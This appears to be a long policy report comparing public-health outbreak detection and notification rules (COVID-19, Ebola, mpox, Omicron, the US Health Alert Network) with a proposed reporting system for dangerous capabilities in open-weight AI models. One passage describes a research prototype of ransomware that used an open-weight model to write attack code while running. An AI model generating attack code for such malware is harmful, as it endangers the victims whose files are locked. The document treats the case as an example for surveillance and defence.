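Medians describe past performance but don't give health ministries a target. In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and several colleagues proposed one called 7-1-7. Under it, a country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the public health authorities responsible for acting within one more day, and have the essential early response in place within another seven days. Early response includes investigating the outbreak, confirming the cause in a laboratory and treating patients safely.

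Aaron Bochner and colleagues (2023) checked 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda against it:

- 54% met the seven-day target for detection;
- 71% met the one-day target for notification;
- 49% met the seven-day target for early response;
- 27% met all three.

These countries had volunteered for the exercise and the researchers worked from old records, so the figures are not a world average. Still, the countries did best at notification, the step that the 24-hour rule in the International Health Regulations governs. Stricter notification deadlines would not have sped up detection of the 46% of events that the health system noticed late.

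The 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was detected very late. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the Zaire strain that most tests look for. Health workers raised the alert on 5 May, but genetic evidence suggests the virus had already been circulating for about seven weeks or more, since early or mid-March. By 16 August there were 5,021 confirmed cases.

WHO compared this with the two earlier outbreaks of the same virus. In Uganda in 2007, when the virus was new to science, confirmation took about 119 days from the first alert. It took 14 days in 2012 and 10 days in 2026. The delay before anyone raised an alert did not shrink in the same way. In 2012 it was at least 35 days, partly because the disease looks like malaria at first. Confirmation in 2026 could have been faster, but the first test was only for the Zaire strain and came back negative, so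 the laboratory in Kinshasa had to run broader tests to find the cause.

In October 2026, WHO set a much harder goal: by 2030, every country should be able to detect and understand a new threat within 24 hours of its appearance (WHO, 2026). Barely half of the events in Bochner's study were detected within a week, so this goal looks aspirational.

### Two failures after detection

GPHIN's analysts saw the first online reports of COVID-19 from Wuhan and put them in the daily summary for Canadian officials. But GPHIN sent no alert, and it had not sent one about anything since May 2019.

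In 2018 the Public Health Agency of Canada, which runs GPHIN, moved the approval of alerts from analysts to senior managers and turned the network's attention towards domestic matters. The criteria for approval were unclear, and the alerts dwindled and then stopped, though nobody appears to have decided to end them. They resumed in August 2020, after the *Globe and Mail* reported on the silence. Canada's Auditor General criticised the lapse in alerts in March 2021, and an independent review of GPHIN reported later that year.

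How much harm this did is uncertain, because ProMED and other services were circulating the Wuhan reports anyway. Foreign subscribers who relied on GPHIN lost one warning among several. The more troubling lesson is that an alert system can stop sending warnings while its software runs normally and its staff still come to work. Managers may hold back alerts because a false alarm can embarrass them, and they can usually defend withholding a true one by saying that the evidence was thin at the time.

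With mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, the failure came later, after the outbreak had been detected and reported. WHO ended its first mpox emergency in May 2023. That same year, doctors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo saw more cases and a new pattern of spread through sexual contact, and scientists identified a new variant, which WHO calls clade Ib. WHO published a notice about sexual transmission in the country in November 2023, but the large international response came only after WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declared emergencies in August 2024.

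The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group led by former heads of government, published a report on this in October 2026. Els Torreele, who co-wrote it, said that many alarm bells were ringing but "nobody was really listening until August 2024" (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*). Rich countries had received vaccines during the first emergency, but the Congo had not. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, argues that by the time anyone declares an emergency, it is already too late for many people.

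Governments didn't have to act on WHO's notice, which explains their response better than the difficulty of picking out the 2023 signals does. Those signals look clearer in hindsight than they were, since WHO's analysts find about a thousand relevant signals a month, but WHO had already picked this one out and published it. No alert between a routine bulletin and a declared emergency came with vaccines or money, and governments kept that gap when they rejected the "early action alert".

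### Who would notice a dangerous capability first

Once a model's weights are public, someone other than the developer may well be the first to notice a dangerous capability. It could be an academic group that trains the model further, a security firm that finds the model in malware, or hobbyists who swap modified versions on a public forum and boast about what those versions can do.

There is already a small example of finding an AI capability this way. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files for payment, that used an open-weight AI model to write its attack code as it ran. The model was gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released about three weeks earlier. ESET had seen no real attacks and thought the program might be a prototype. It was a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study and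 uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site. No criminal or victim was involved, but the capability was real, and ESET had alerted the public to it by examining files that strangers had uploaded. ProMED would probably have labelled ESET's first report a request for information, and that label would have been about right.

A scanning service for AI could copy much of EIOS. Its software could read forums, security bulletins and the descriptions that people attach to modified models, and analysts could pick out the few items worth testing. Testing would take the most effort. WHO's analysts categorised 70 signals in three weeks, or about 23 a week. An AI service with the same number would need a laboratory to attempt 23 elicitation studies a week, some of which could take many days each. The service would have to choose which signals to test, and it would sometimes choose wrongly.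 The negative Ebola test is also a reason to be cautious about clearing a model on the strength of one standard test.

This method would work less well for AI capabilities than for disease, for two reasons. First, sick people go to hospitals whether or not anyone wants the outbreak known, but someone who discovers a dangerous capability and means to use it will keep quiet, so scanning forums would mostly find people who are curious or boasting. Second, a public report of cholera does not help anyone spread it, but a post explaining how to get a working attack out of a model gives the attack to every reader. Moderators of a similar service for AI would need a private way to receive such findings, and they would have to publish the warning without the instructions.

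Outside testers do not need the developer's permission, but their employers and governments can still retaliate against them, as Zaki found. A service that relies on volunteers would therefore need to protect their identities.

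## How the first reports of COVID-19 were verified and passed on

When WHO's analysts find a newspaper story about an outbreak, the regulations require WHO to ask the government concerned about it before acting. They also control who else hears about the outbreak in the meantime. The first month of COVID-19 is a well-documented test of these rules. WHO declared an emergency 30 days after the first report, and there were surprisingly few clear breaches of the rules in that time.

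### The rules on unofficial reports

Article 9(1) lets WHO use reports from any source, including news sites and other governments. WHO must assess each report and share the information with the state where the event is reportedly happening. Before taking any action, it must also consult that state and try to get the report verified. Verification here means only that the state itself provides information "confirming the status of an event", so WHO does not run its own tests. WHO may keep its source confidential only where this is "duly justified", so a doctor who tips it off is not guaranteed anonymity.

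Under Article 10, when WHO asks a state to verify an event that may be a PHEIC, the state has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and the same 24 hours to send whatever public health information is available. A government that wants to stall can send an acknowledgement and very little else, because it decides what information counts as available. WHO makes these requests when there are strong indications of international consequences, according to Hamblion's *IHR Operational Processes*, a set of slides from WHO's public health intelligence unit.

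Article 11 covers telling everyone else. WHO must send all states, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a health risk. However, it generally has to hold back what the affected state has told it through a notification or a consultation until at least one of these conditions applies:

- the event has become a PHEIC;
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally;
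- control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- the movement of travellers or goods calls for international controls immediately.

News reports do not get this protection. Governments therefore have a reason to come forward early, because WHO treats what they volunteer more discreetly than what it finds on its own. WHO can publish the protected information only after sharing it with states, and only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

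WHO posts confidential notices on a secure website that the National IHR Focal Points can read. The affected state's Focal Point first checks the draft for accuracy. The public version is a bulletin called Disease Outbreak News, which between 10 and 50 people help produce and clear. Hamblion reports that WHO issues about ten confidential notices and five public bulletins in an average month.

If the state does not cooperate, WHO has few options. It must offer to help assess the event, and can offer to send experts to work on site. If the state refuses and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states, while taking that state's views into account and encouraging it to accept help. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should", which makes it harder for WHO to justify staying silent, but WHO still cannot send investigators into a country without permission.

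### From a leaked notice to a declared emergency

On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin linked to a seafood market. The notices leaked online the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, while medical workers, including the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, discussed the cases in chat groups. The next morning the Chinese business site Finance Sina reported on one of the notices.

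The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) describes three routes by which WHO heard of the outbreak on 31 December. ProMED posted a machine translation of the Finance Sina story, and EIOS picked it up. Taiwan's disease control agency, which had seen media reports, emailed WHO to ask for more information. In the afternoon, the Wuhan commission published a bulletin describing 27 cases, and WHO's office in China spotted it. The information in all three cases came from the Wuhan commission, in two of them through its leaked notices.

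The table gives the delay at each later step and the rule that applied to it.

| Date | Step | Delay | Rule | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | WHO learns of the cases | 1 day after the notices leaked | None for WHO | Not applicable |
| 1 January | WHO asks China for information | 1 day after learning of the cases | No fixed deadline | Not applicable |
| 3 January | China gives WHO information on 44 cases | 2 days after the first request | Reply and available information within 24 hours | Depends on which request counts |
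| 5 January | Confidential notice to all states | 2 days after China's reply, 5 after WHO learned of the cases | "As soon as possible" | Arguable |
| 5 January | First Disease Outbreak News bulletin | Same day as the confidential notice | Other information already public | Yes |
| 11 January | Genome published | 9 days after a laboratory had nearly all of it | Timely laboratory results "where possible" | Doubtful |
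| 23 January | Emergency Committee splits | 18 days after the notice to states | No fixed deadline | Not applicable |
| 30 January | WHO declares a PHEIC | 7 days after the split, 30 after WHO learned of the cases | No fixed deadline | Not applicable |

China's reply is the only step in the table with a deadline in hours, and it is hard to say whether China met it. In its own timeline, WHO (2020) records a request for information on 1 January, a letter repeating the request on 2 January, and an answer on 3 January. Counting from the first request, China was about a day late. But the Independent Panel dates the formal request for verification under Article 10 to 3 January, which would mean China answered on time. The Congressional Research Service also reports that, on 31 December, WHO headquarters had already told its China office to seek verification. A similar rule for AI should count the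 deadline from the first written question. Otherwise, a government could leave an informal enquiry unanswered for two days without missing the deadline.

China also had a separate duty to notify WHO without being asked, if the Annex 2 flowchart required it. An unexplained cluster of pneumonia was clearly unusual, and the illness was serious enough to worry the doctors treating it, so even with what officials knew then, they could probably have answered yes to two of the flowchart's questions, enough to require notification. The regulations allow 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification, so the deadline was 2 January if the count starts at the city's notices of 30 December, or 3 January if it starts at the public bulletin. China briefed WHO on 3 January, which looks close to what the regulations allow, although WHO had already asked twice.

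The older rules were stricter on this point. Under the 1951 regulations, a government had 24 hours from *learning* of an infected area to report it (Villarreal, 2022, *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State*). That deadline worked for six named diseases that doctors could recognise, but an unknown disease needs an assessment first.

### Who heard first

The confidential stage hardly mattered in this case, because the leak had already made secrecy pointless. WHO told its network of partner health agencies and laboratories on 2 January and posted about the cluster on Twitter on 4 January. It sent governments the detailed confidential notice only on 5 January, the same day it issued a public bulletin.

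The notice told governments to take precautions against acute respiratory infections, and the bulletin said that WHO's existing recommendations for such infections still applied. This advice was reasonable given the evidence on 5 January, but a busy health ministry could read it without taking any further action.

WHO issued the notice five days after first hearing of the outbreak, which is slow for a message about something already in the news. Part of the delay came from waiting for China's answer. WHO could have told other states sooner, in confidence, that it had an unverified report and had asked China about it. That message would have needed very little drafting, and Article 11 did not require WHO to wait for full details.

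### The genome and the question of spread

The nine-day delay in publishing the genome probably did more harm than China's two-day delay in replying. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had nearly the whole sequence on 2 January. A team at the Shanghai Public Health Centre sequenced another sample and submitted the complete genome to GenBank, an open database, on 5 January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. On 13 January WHO published a partner laboratory's test protocol, and Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China, a woman who had flown in from Wuhan on 8 January. Before that week, a foreign hospital with a suspicious patient could rule out influenza and other known infections but had no specific test for the new one.

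Outsiders can already examine a downloadable AI model, but they may lack the elicitation method that brought out the dangerous capability. Without it, other governments would be in roughly the same position as foreign laboratories in the first days of January 2020, which knew of a worrying report but could not check it properly. But a working elicitation method could help an attacker immediately, whereas a viral genome mainly helps people make tests and vaccines. This is a reason to send the method only to a few laboratories that can repeat the work, and to give everyone else a less detailed warning.

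WHO also struggled to describe how the virus spread. On 14 January its staff told journalists it was "certainly possible" that there was limited transmission between people. The same day, WHO tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of transmission between people. Both statements were accurate, but a reader could easily take the tweet to mean that people were not infecting each other. WHO's regional office reported evidence of limited transmission between people on 19 January. The next day, Chinese experts confirmed on national television that people were infecting each other and that health workers had caught the disease.

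The Independent Panel thought WHO should have told countries to assume the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise, given what doctors already knew about respiratory infections. This seems right for a new coronavirus after SARS. But assuming the worst about every unexplained cluster would produce a great many alarms, so choosing a default for each type of danger would be more workable.

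### A committee with only two options

The Emergency Committee, 15 independent experts, met on 22 January and could not reach a conclusion on the limited information it had. It met again the next day and split evenly. Several members wanted more information before choosing, because they could not recommend any level of warning short of a PHEIC. The Director-General accepted the committee's advice and did not declare one. He travelled to Beijing, met President Xi Jinping on 28 January, and called the committee back for 30 January. It advised that the outbreak met the criteria, and he declared a PHEIC that day. There were then 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, and the virus had spread from person to person in four of those countries.

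The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January. Under the regulations, the final decision was the Director-General's, so he did not have to wait. Overruling an evenly divided committee would have been legal but uncomfortable, particularly when WHO needed China's permission for any further visit. If the regulations had included an intermediate level of alert, the committee might well have agreed on that on 23 January.

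### Slow rules or poor compliance

Two reviews from the spring of 2021 disagreed about how much of the problem lay in the regulations themselves. The Independent Panel blamed them heavily, calling them a conservative instrument that tends to "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". It contrasted the speed of online outbreak reporting with the slow handling of information under the regulations' confidentiality and verification steps. Its companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), added that some duties to share information were too vague. The Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) reported that the panel wanted WHO to have the power to send investigators quickly and publish their findings without delay.

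The review committee of experts that WHO convened under the International Health Regulations concluded that the regulations were largely sound but that governments and WHO had not fully applied them (WHO, *Report of the Review Committee*, 2021). It did propose adding a public notice for events that needed urgent action but did not meet the criteria for a public health emergency of international concern, much like the "early action alert" that governments later rejected.

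The timeline partly supports both the panel and the committee. Most of the steps between 31 December and 30 January had no fixed deadline, so everyone could have followed the rules exactly and still taken a month, which supports the panel. The delay in sharing the genome supports the committee, because states already had a duty to share laboratory results in good time. So does the week after 23 January, when the Director-General could have declared an emergency but chose not to. On balance, the panel has the better case about speed, but its proposal for investigators asked a lot of governments. They did not adopt it in 2024, and WHO still needs a country's invitation to enter.

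*The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises the Chinese government's own account, a white paper titled *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*. That account begins on 27 December, when a Wuhan hospital reported several unexplained pneumonia cases to the district disease control centre. The city published its bulletin on 31 December and told people to wear masks in public and avoid crowded places. On 12 January it renamed the illness "pneumonia caused by a novel coronavirus". National officials shared the virus's genome with WHO, and an international database published it.

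These dates mostly match the panel's, but the accounts differ on what happened between them. The summary of the white paper leaves out the near-complete genome of 2 January, and the Congressional Research Service records that the authorities disciplined people who had shared information about the outbreak. The panel praised the Wuhan doctors who noticed the unusual cases and sent off samples. But in an interim report in January 2021, it found that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures "more forcefully", according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

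### Would a faster warning have changed the outcome?

*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study of field epidemiologists, argues that slow local reporting of the COVID-19 outbreak and its extent delayed the global response by several weeks, which allowed the outbreak to grow into a pandemic.

How governments responded to the warning makes this doubtful. When the Emergency Committee recommended the PHEIC, it said countries could still interrupt the spread of the virus if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. Most countries did not begin these measures in earnest until March. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". WHO kept repeating its message that month. The Director-General told governments on 4 February, when there were 176 cases outside China, that they had a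 "window of opportunity", and a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts warned on 24 February that much of the world was not ready. On 11 March, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

That was 41 days after the PHEIC declaration, longer than the 30 days WHO had taken to make it. If the Emergency Committee had agreed to declare a PHEIC on 23 January and governments had behaved in the same way, the gap would have been 48 days.

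The panel explained that many governments did not understand how serious the threat was or know what to do about it, and that waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Faster notification would not have solved either problem. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, which summarises a later study of the same chronology, also notes that most countries introduced containment measures only after the virus had spread substantially within their borders.

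Early warning can still be useful, because some governments did act on thin evidence. By 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong had both announced that they would screen arriving travellers, and the panel found that countries that moved early fared much better. Several of the places hit hardest by SARS had rebuilt their emergency systems afterwards, so they had plans ready when the news came. A few extra days and an earlier genome would have been valuable to them.

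The other reason is that Wuhan had few restrictions on movement before the lockdown of 23 January, and people were travelling widely within China and abroad. If officials had acknowledged transmission between people a week or two earlier, the lockdown might have come sooner and fewer infected travellers would have left. This is probably the strongest argument for speed, though most of the benefit would have come from China's own response. Notifying WHO faster would have done much less alone.

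The PHEIC came with advice on what to do, but the response in February was still weak, so adding recommended actions to an AI capability warning may not be enough. Governments might do better to agree in advance on a few cheap first steps to take after any credible warning, such as checking which of their hospitals and utilities are exposed. Then nobody would have to win an argument about costs while the evidence is still thin.

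### How quickly governments usually reply

COVID-19 is an extreme case. Between 2007 and 2022, states reported 4,861 events to WHO under the regulations, and WHO declared seven PHEICs, or about one for every 700 events. Most verification requests concern outbreaks that few people outside the country hear about.

Hamblion reports that in 2022, 66% of responses to verification requests arrived in 24 to 48 hours. The regulations allow 24 hours, so a reply after 40 hours is late but still counts towards the 66%. The figure does not show how many replies came in under a day, and because it is a share of responses, it leaves out requests that were never answered. The safest reading is that governments often answer within a couple of days and that the 24-hour limit works more as a target than a rule.

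A newer percentage does not seem to be public. At the World Health Assembly in May 2026, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, complained that WHO's report on the regulations was fragmented and incomplete, and asked for more information on verification requests that states had not addressed within 24 hours and the reasons for the delays. It would be useful to know whether the late replies come mainly from poor countries with one overworked Focal Point or from governments that could reply on time but prefer not to.

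Fear of travel and trade restrictions is one motive for the second kind of delay. Villarreal adds that governments worry about looking ineffective to their own people and to other countries, and that some have no habit of publishing official information even at home. He also points out that no health system can detect every case, so governments sometimes fail to report cases because they don't know about them. For the first few days, WHO may not be able to tell whether a government is withholding information or doesn't have it, and must decide how long to keep asking before it tells everyone else.

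## What happened to southern Africa after it reported Omicron

In November 2021, laboratories in South Africa and Botswana found a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, published its genome and told WHO about it within days. Despite this openness, other countries closed their borders to both.

### From a test result to a travel ban

The first clue in South Africa came from a common laboratory test that looks for several of the virus's genes. In mid-November, the test began to miss one of these genes in samples from around Pretoria, where cases were rising. Alpha, an earlier variant, had caused the same result but was rare in South Africa, so laboratories sequenced these samples first. Most of the dates that follow come from *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022).

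- **11 November:** Health workers in Gaborone, Botswana, take four samples that turn out to come from a group of visiting diplomats. A laboratory sequences them on 17 and 18 November as part of its weekly surveillance.
- **19 November:** South African scientists get results from eight samples, all of a new lineage. They soon find it in 29 of 32 routine samples from across Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg and Pretoria.
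- **23 November:** The Botswana team uploads its sequences to GISAID, a shared database of virus genomes, a day after alerting its health ministry.
- **24 November:** South Africa reports the variant to WHO.
- **26 November:** WHO designates it a "variant of concern" and names it Omicron. Flight bans are already starting, with Britain in the lead.
- **28 November:** 56 countries have travel measures in place against the variant.

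South Africa reported Omicron five days after its first sequencing result on 19 November, and WHO (2021) praised South Africa and Botswana for their speed and openness. The regulations allow 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify WHO, so a very strict reading might have required a report by 22 November. However, nobody knew on 19 November whether the new lineage was dangerous.

The figure of 56 comes from the same WHO advice and covers any travel measure meant to delay the variant's arrival, so it probably includes testing and quarantine rules. *Travel ban*, a report from those days by the South African radio station OFM, said at least 30 countries had banned or restricted travel to and from South Africa.

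The travel bans applied to the countries that had found the variant, though it may not have originated there. Viana and colleagues estimated that the common ancestor of the main Omicron strain existed around 9 October, more than a month before anyone noticed it. They warned that its spread out of Gauteng did not prove it had started there. Hong Kong found the variant in a traveller from South Africa at almost the same time as southern Africa did, so it had already left the region.

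### What the bans cost and what they bought

South Africa's tourism industry felt the effect within hours. Two trade associations surveyed just over 600 of their members and estimated that bookings worth more than a billion rand, about $62 million, were cancelled over one weekend. If the bans stayed in place, the firms expected to lose 78% of their business from December to March, according to Travel News' *Inbound tourism’s loss is over R1bn*. In a separate survey by the Western Cape Government (2021), 77% of 635 respondents had lost December bookings, and 41% had lost at least half of them.

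These early figures cover only tourism and come from businesses that badly wanted the bans lifted. Some travellers would also have cancelled because of the variant, even without the bans. But the losses continued after the bans were lifted. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, and the head of one hotel group told Travel News (*Can domestic travel be industry's saving grace?*) that this had made no difference to bookings, mainly because travellers did not trust their own government to keep the rules the same.

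WHO advised on 30 November that blanket travel bans would not prevent international spread and would discourage countries from reporting. It was right about the spread, since 87 countries had detected Omicron by 16 December.

A travel ban can still delay a variant's spread. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions in reducing SARS-CoV-2* examined Canada's five-month ban on flights from India during the spread of Delta, an earlier variant. It counted 206 separate introductions of Delta during the ban and estimated that there would have been about 1,109 without the ban. The benefit faded as Delta spread in other countries and travellers arrived by other routes.

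If a ban had cut introductions of Omicron by the same proportion, a little over fivefold, the epidemic would have needed about two and a half doublings to make up the difference. Viana and colleagues estimated doubling times of 2.8 to 5.1 days in southern Africa, so the delay would have been roughly seven to twelve days. This estimate is generous, because Omicron was already in many countries. A health minister might still want those days, which makes it hard for governments to promise never to impose a ban.

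### What Article 43 asks of a country that closes its border

The regulations allow a state to go further than WHO recommends. Under Article 43, its measures must rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and they must not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative that would protect people equally well. The state has further duties if a measure significantly interferes with traffic, which generally means refusing entry to travellers or goods or delaying them for more than 24 hours. It must then give WHO its reasons and report the measure within 48 hours of starting it, as Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* sets out. WHO passes the reasons to other governments and can ask the state to reconsider. The state must review the measure within three months.

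None of these rules prevents a country from starting a ban. The country gives notice afterwards, WHO can only ask it to reconsider, and Britain's ban ended long before a three-month review would have been due.

It is unclear how many of the 56 countries met the 48-hour deadline. In its advice, WHO reminded them to keep sending their reasons but did not say how many had. The outcome suggests that having to explain a ban deterred very few of them.

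In negotiations that began in 2022, governments proposed amendments to narrow this freedom, but the package they adopted in 2024 made only one change to how Article 43 works. A state hurt by a ban could already ask the state that imposed it for talks. It can now make that request through WHO's Director-General, who may help the two sides reach a solution. If this rule had existed in November 2021, South Africa could have sought the Director-General's help, but it would still have had no right to have the flights restored.

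### Why a government might keep quiet

A country that reports an outbreak is harmed by doing so, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, describes this as a commitment problem. All governments would be safer if they promised not to punish countries that report outbreaks, but nobody believes the promise because each government will want to close its border once an outbreak is public. She also argues that WHO's declaration of an emergency can itself provoke such barriers.

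*Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) turns the argument into a small formal model. It sets the damage from a severe outbreak at 1, the damage prevented by other countries' help at *m*, and the harm from their bans at *b*. A government that reports the outbreak ends up with −(1 − *m*) − *b*. A government that successfully hides it gets no help and no bans, and ends up with −1. Reporting therefore leaves a government better off only when *m* is greater than *b*.

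If WHO knows about the outbreak and will publish the information whether or not the government reports it, the government gets the help and faces the bans either way. It also loses a little reputation if it stays silent, so reporting becomes the better choice even when the bans are severe.

Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) point out that the threat of sanctions discourages a country from searching for outbreaks as well as from reporting them. A government that hasn't found an outbreak doesn't have to conceal one to avoid sanctions.

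### Evidence that punishment delays reports

The most direct test is *Concealing Disease*, in which Worsnop used data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to examine whether slow states were unable or unwilling to report faster. She found that unwillingness contributed to the delays, so better laboratories alone may not remove them.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) describes how the incentives to report meningitis changed twice. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, reportedly focusing on travellers from countries where the disease was common. Many could not afford the vaccine. This gave African governments a reason not to report cases. From 1996, a new international scheme supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, which gave them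 a reason to report.

The researchers recorded whether each of 54 African countries reported any meningitis each year, and used measles reports as a comparison. Relative to the trend before 1988, the share of countries reporting meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rule and rose by about 6 points a year under the vaccine scheme. After adjusting for the trend in measles, they found a smaller, statistically weak fall of 3.4 points and a rise of 6.6 points. The evidence that help encourages reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that punishment discourages it.

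Most of the drop came from countries outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. This fits concealment better than a real fall in disease, because nobody would have believed a country inside the belt that suddenly reported no cases. However, the vaccine scheme also brought a standard method of reporting, which may explain part of the later rise. The study also measured only whether countries reported, not how quickly.

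Ge tested the model by counting WHO's public outbreak bulletins before and after the 2005 regulations, which let WHO publish without the affected state's consent. Under the model, countries politically distant from the United States and its allies should face the harshest bans. Bulletins increased for these countries but not for countries distant from China or Russia. However, WHO writes the bulletins, so the increase could have come from WHO using its new power, even if governments were no more forthcoming.

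Staff shortages, as well as fear, can delay outbreak reporting. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, who most often rated a shortage of staff as a high-impact obstacle (50%), compared with 43% for fear of punishment or blame and 36% for fear of economic damage. One respondent described a cholera outbreak that a tourist town did not want to declare. Most respondents in high-income countries thought economic fears had no effect, but there were only eight respondents in that group.

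### Why South Africa reported anyway

Omicron is a counterexample to the idea that travel bans deter countries from reporting. South African officials reported the variant even though, after almost two years of border closures, they must have known that doing so would bring more. The bans didn't stop scientists from sharing data either. Viana and colleagues had 248 Omicron genomes from southern Africa on 7 December and 553 of the main strain alone by 11 December.

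Habit and professional pride probably explain some of this. But South Africa would also have gained very little by staying silent. Botswana had already uploaded its sequences, Hong Kong had a case, and the variant was spreading so fast that another country would have identified it within days. In Ge's model, even a government that expects bans should report in that situation.

South Africa's prompt report of Omicron can't settle the question by itself. Outbreaks that governments successfully hide never enter the data, so the known cases make governments look more honest than they are. The Omicron case also doesn't show what South Africa, or other countries that watched what happened to it, will do next time.

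### Who pays for reporting a dangerous model

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in weights it has already published gets very little from reporting it. It can't recall the copies. Governments may ban the model, victims of a later attack may sue, and customers may move to a competitor that hasn't reported the same capability in its own model. The report is also written proof of what the developer knew. The US order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models from every customer for more than two weeks, showed other companies how damaging a capability finding can be to a developer.

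The easiest way for a developer to avoid all this is to test less thoroughly. Inadequate testing is harder to detect than a hidden outbreak, because failing to elicit a capability looks much like finding that the model lacks it.

Governments have more mixed incentives. A state whose companies export open-weight models has a reason to stay quiet about their dangers, much as a tourist destination has a reason to stay quiet about cholera. But a state that reports a rival country's model loses almost nothing and may win customers for its own companies. Designers of an AI notification system should therefore expect too few reports about domestic models and some exaggerated reports about foreign ones. The health regulations were designed mainly to address underreporting. Independent testing before any public accusation would help with exaggeration.

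### Remedies

Given the meningitis study, helping those who report seems to be the best-supported remedy. The vaccine scheme worked because the help was valuable and countries had to report to get it. For a government, the AI equivalent could be experts and money to protect its hospitals and utilities. An equally attractive offer for a developer is harder to think of. Free testing by a government laboratory would save it some money, but probably much less than a ban would cost it.

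Governments could also agree not to ban a model solely because its developer reported a problem. Worsnop's objection applies to this promise too. But the promise may be easier to keep for models with downloadable weights, because a ban does little about copies people already have, so ministers would lose less by waiting.

Legal protection for good-faith reports addresses the fear of blame. It could stop an employer from dismissing the researcher who sent a warning, and stop a court from treating the warning as an admission of fault. It should not cover harm caused by the original release, or a developer could publish a model carelessly and gain immunity by reporting it the next day.

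The Asia-Pacific epidemiologists trusted penalties for concealment least. Only 20% thought that punishing people who fail to report would have a high impact, against 45% for rewards and 54% for a legal mandate. Penalties also depend on someone discovering the concealment. Outside testers can help by examining published weights, but they can't see what the developer knew or when. Fines for hiding known dangers could back up AI companies' statutory reporting duties, but they also give companies more reason not to look for dangers, unless the law requires competent testing as well.

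Another possibility is to penalize silence. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) studied "preemptive sanctions", which countries impose because they fear an outbreak that no one has confirmed. If a silent country may face sanctions anyway, it has less to lose by reporting. A government could similarly refuse to buy services built on any powerful open-weight model whose developer had published no serious test results. This would most hurt universities and small developers, which may have nothing to hide but can't afford the tests.

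## How the US Health Alert Network grades and delivers warnings

A government that receives a warning still has to get it to the people who can act on it. Notifications under the International Health Regulations pass between governments and WHO, and the officials who handle them don't treat patients. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, runs the Health Alert Network (HAN), which carries urgent messages to doctors, laboratories and local health officials.

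CDC set up the network in the late 1990s, when officials were worried about bioterrorism. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, staff sent the network's fifth numbered message, CDC's *Health Alert Network Command Center* (2001). They had already sent two national alerts about the attacks. In this message, they asked every state to check the contact details CDC held for its health officer, chief epidemiologist and laboratory director, and to add people such as round-the-clock duty officers. The request was sensible, but it would have been better to check these details before an emergency.

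### From Atlanta to a clinic

CDC's *Health Alert Network (HAN)* describes the network as the agency's main way of sharing "cleared information" about urgent incidents, meaning text that officials have approved for release. The document does not name the approving official, but CDC usually credits its emergency communication staff as the source of a message.

CDC sends each message to state and local health officers, epidemiologists, laboratory directors, press officers, each state's HAN coordinator and clinicians' organisations. Most of them pass it on. Nebraska's health department, for example, relays messages by email and text to hospitals, pharmacies, vets, dentists and nursing homes (Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services, *Health Alert Network*). Individual doctors can also subscribe to CDC's emails. CDC says its messages go to more than one million people, directly and indirectly,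 but that figure counts recipients rather than readers.

### Four grades and three deadlines

CDC has four types of HAN message. The table's middle column follows the definitions in *HAN Message Types*, a 2014 CDC page from the Center for Preparedness and Response. The forwarding times come from *Health Alert Network* by Utah's health department (Utah DHHS), which sets a deadline for each of the top three grades.

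| Grade | What it asks of the reader | Utah's forwarding time |
|---|---|---|
| Health Alert | Act or pay attention immediately | 1 hour |
| Health Advisory | Carry out the recommendations, though perhaps not immediately | 24 hours |
| Health Update | Read the new information; immediate action is unlikely | 3 business days |
| Info Service | Read general information; immediate action is unlikely | None listed |

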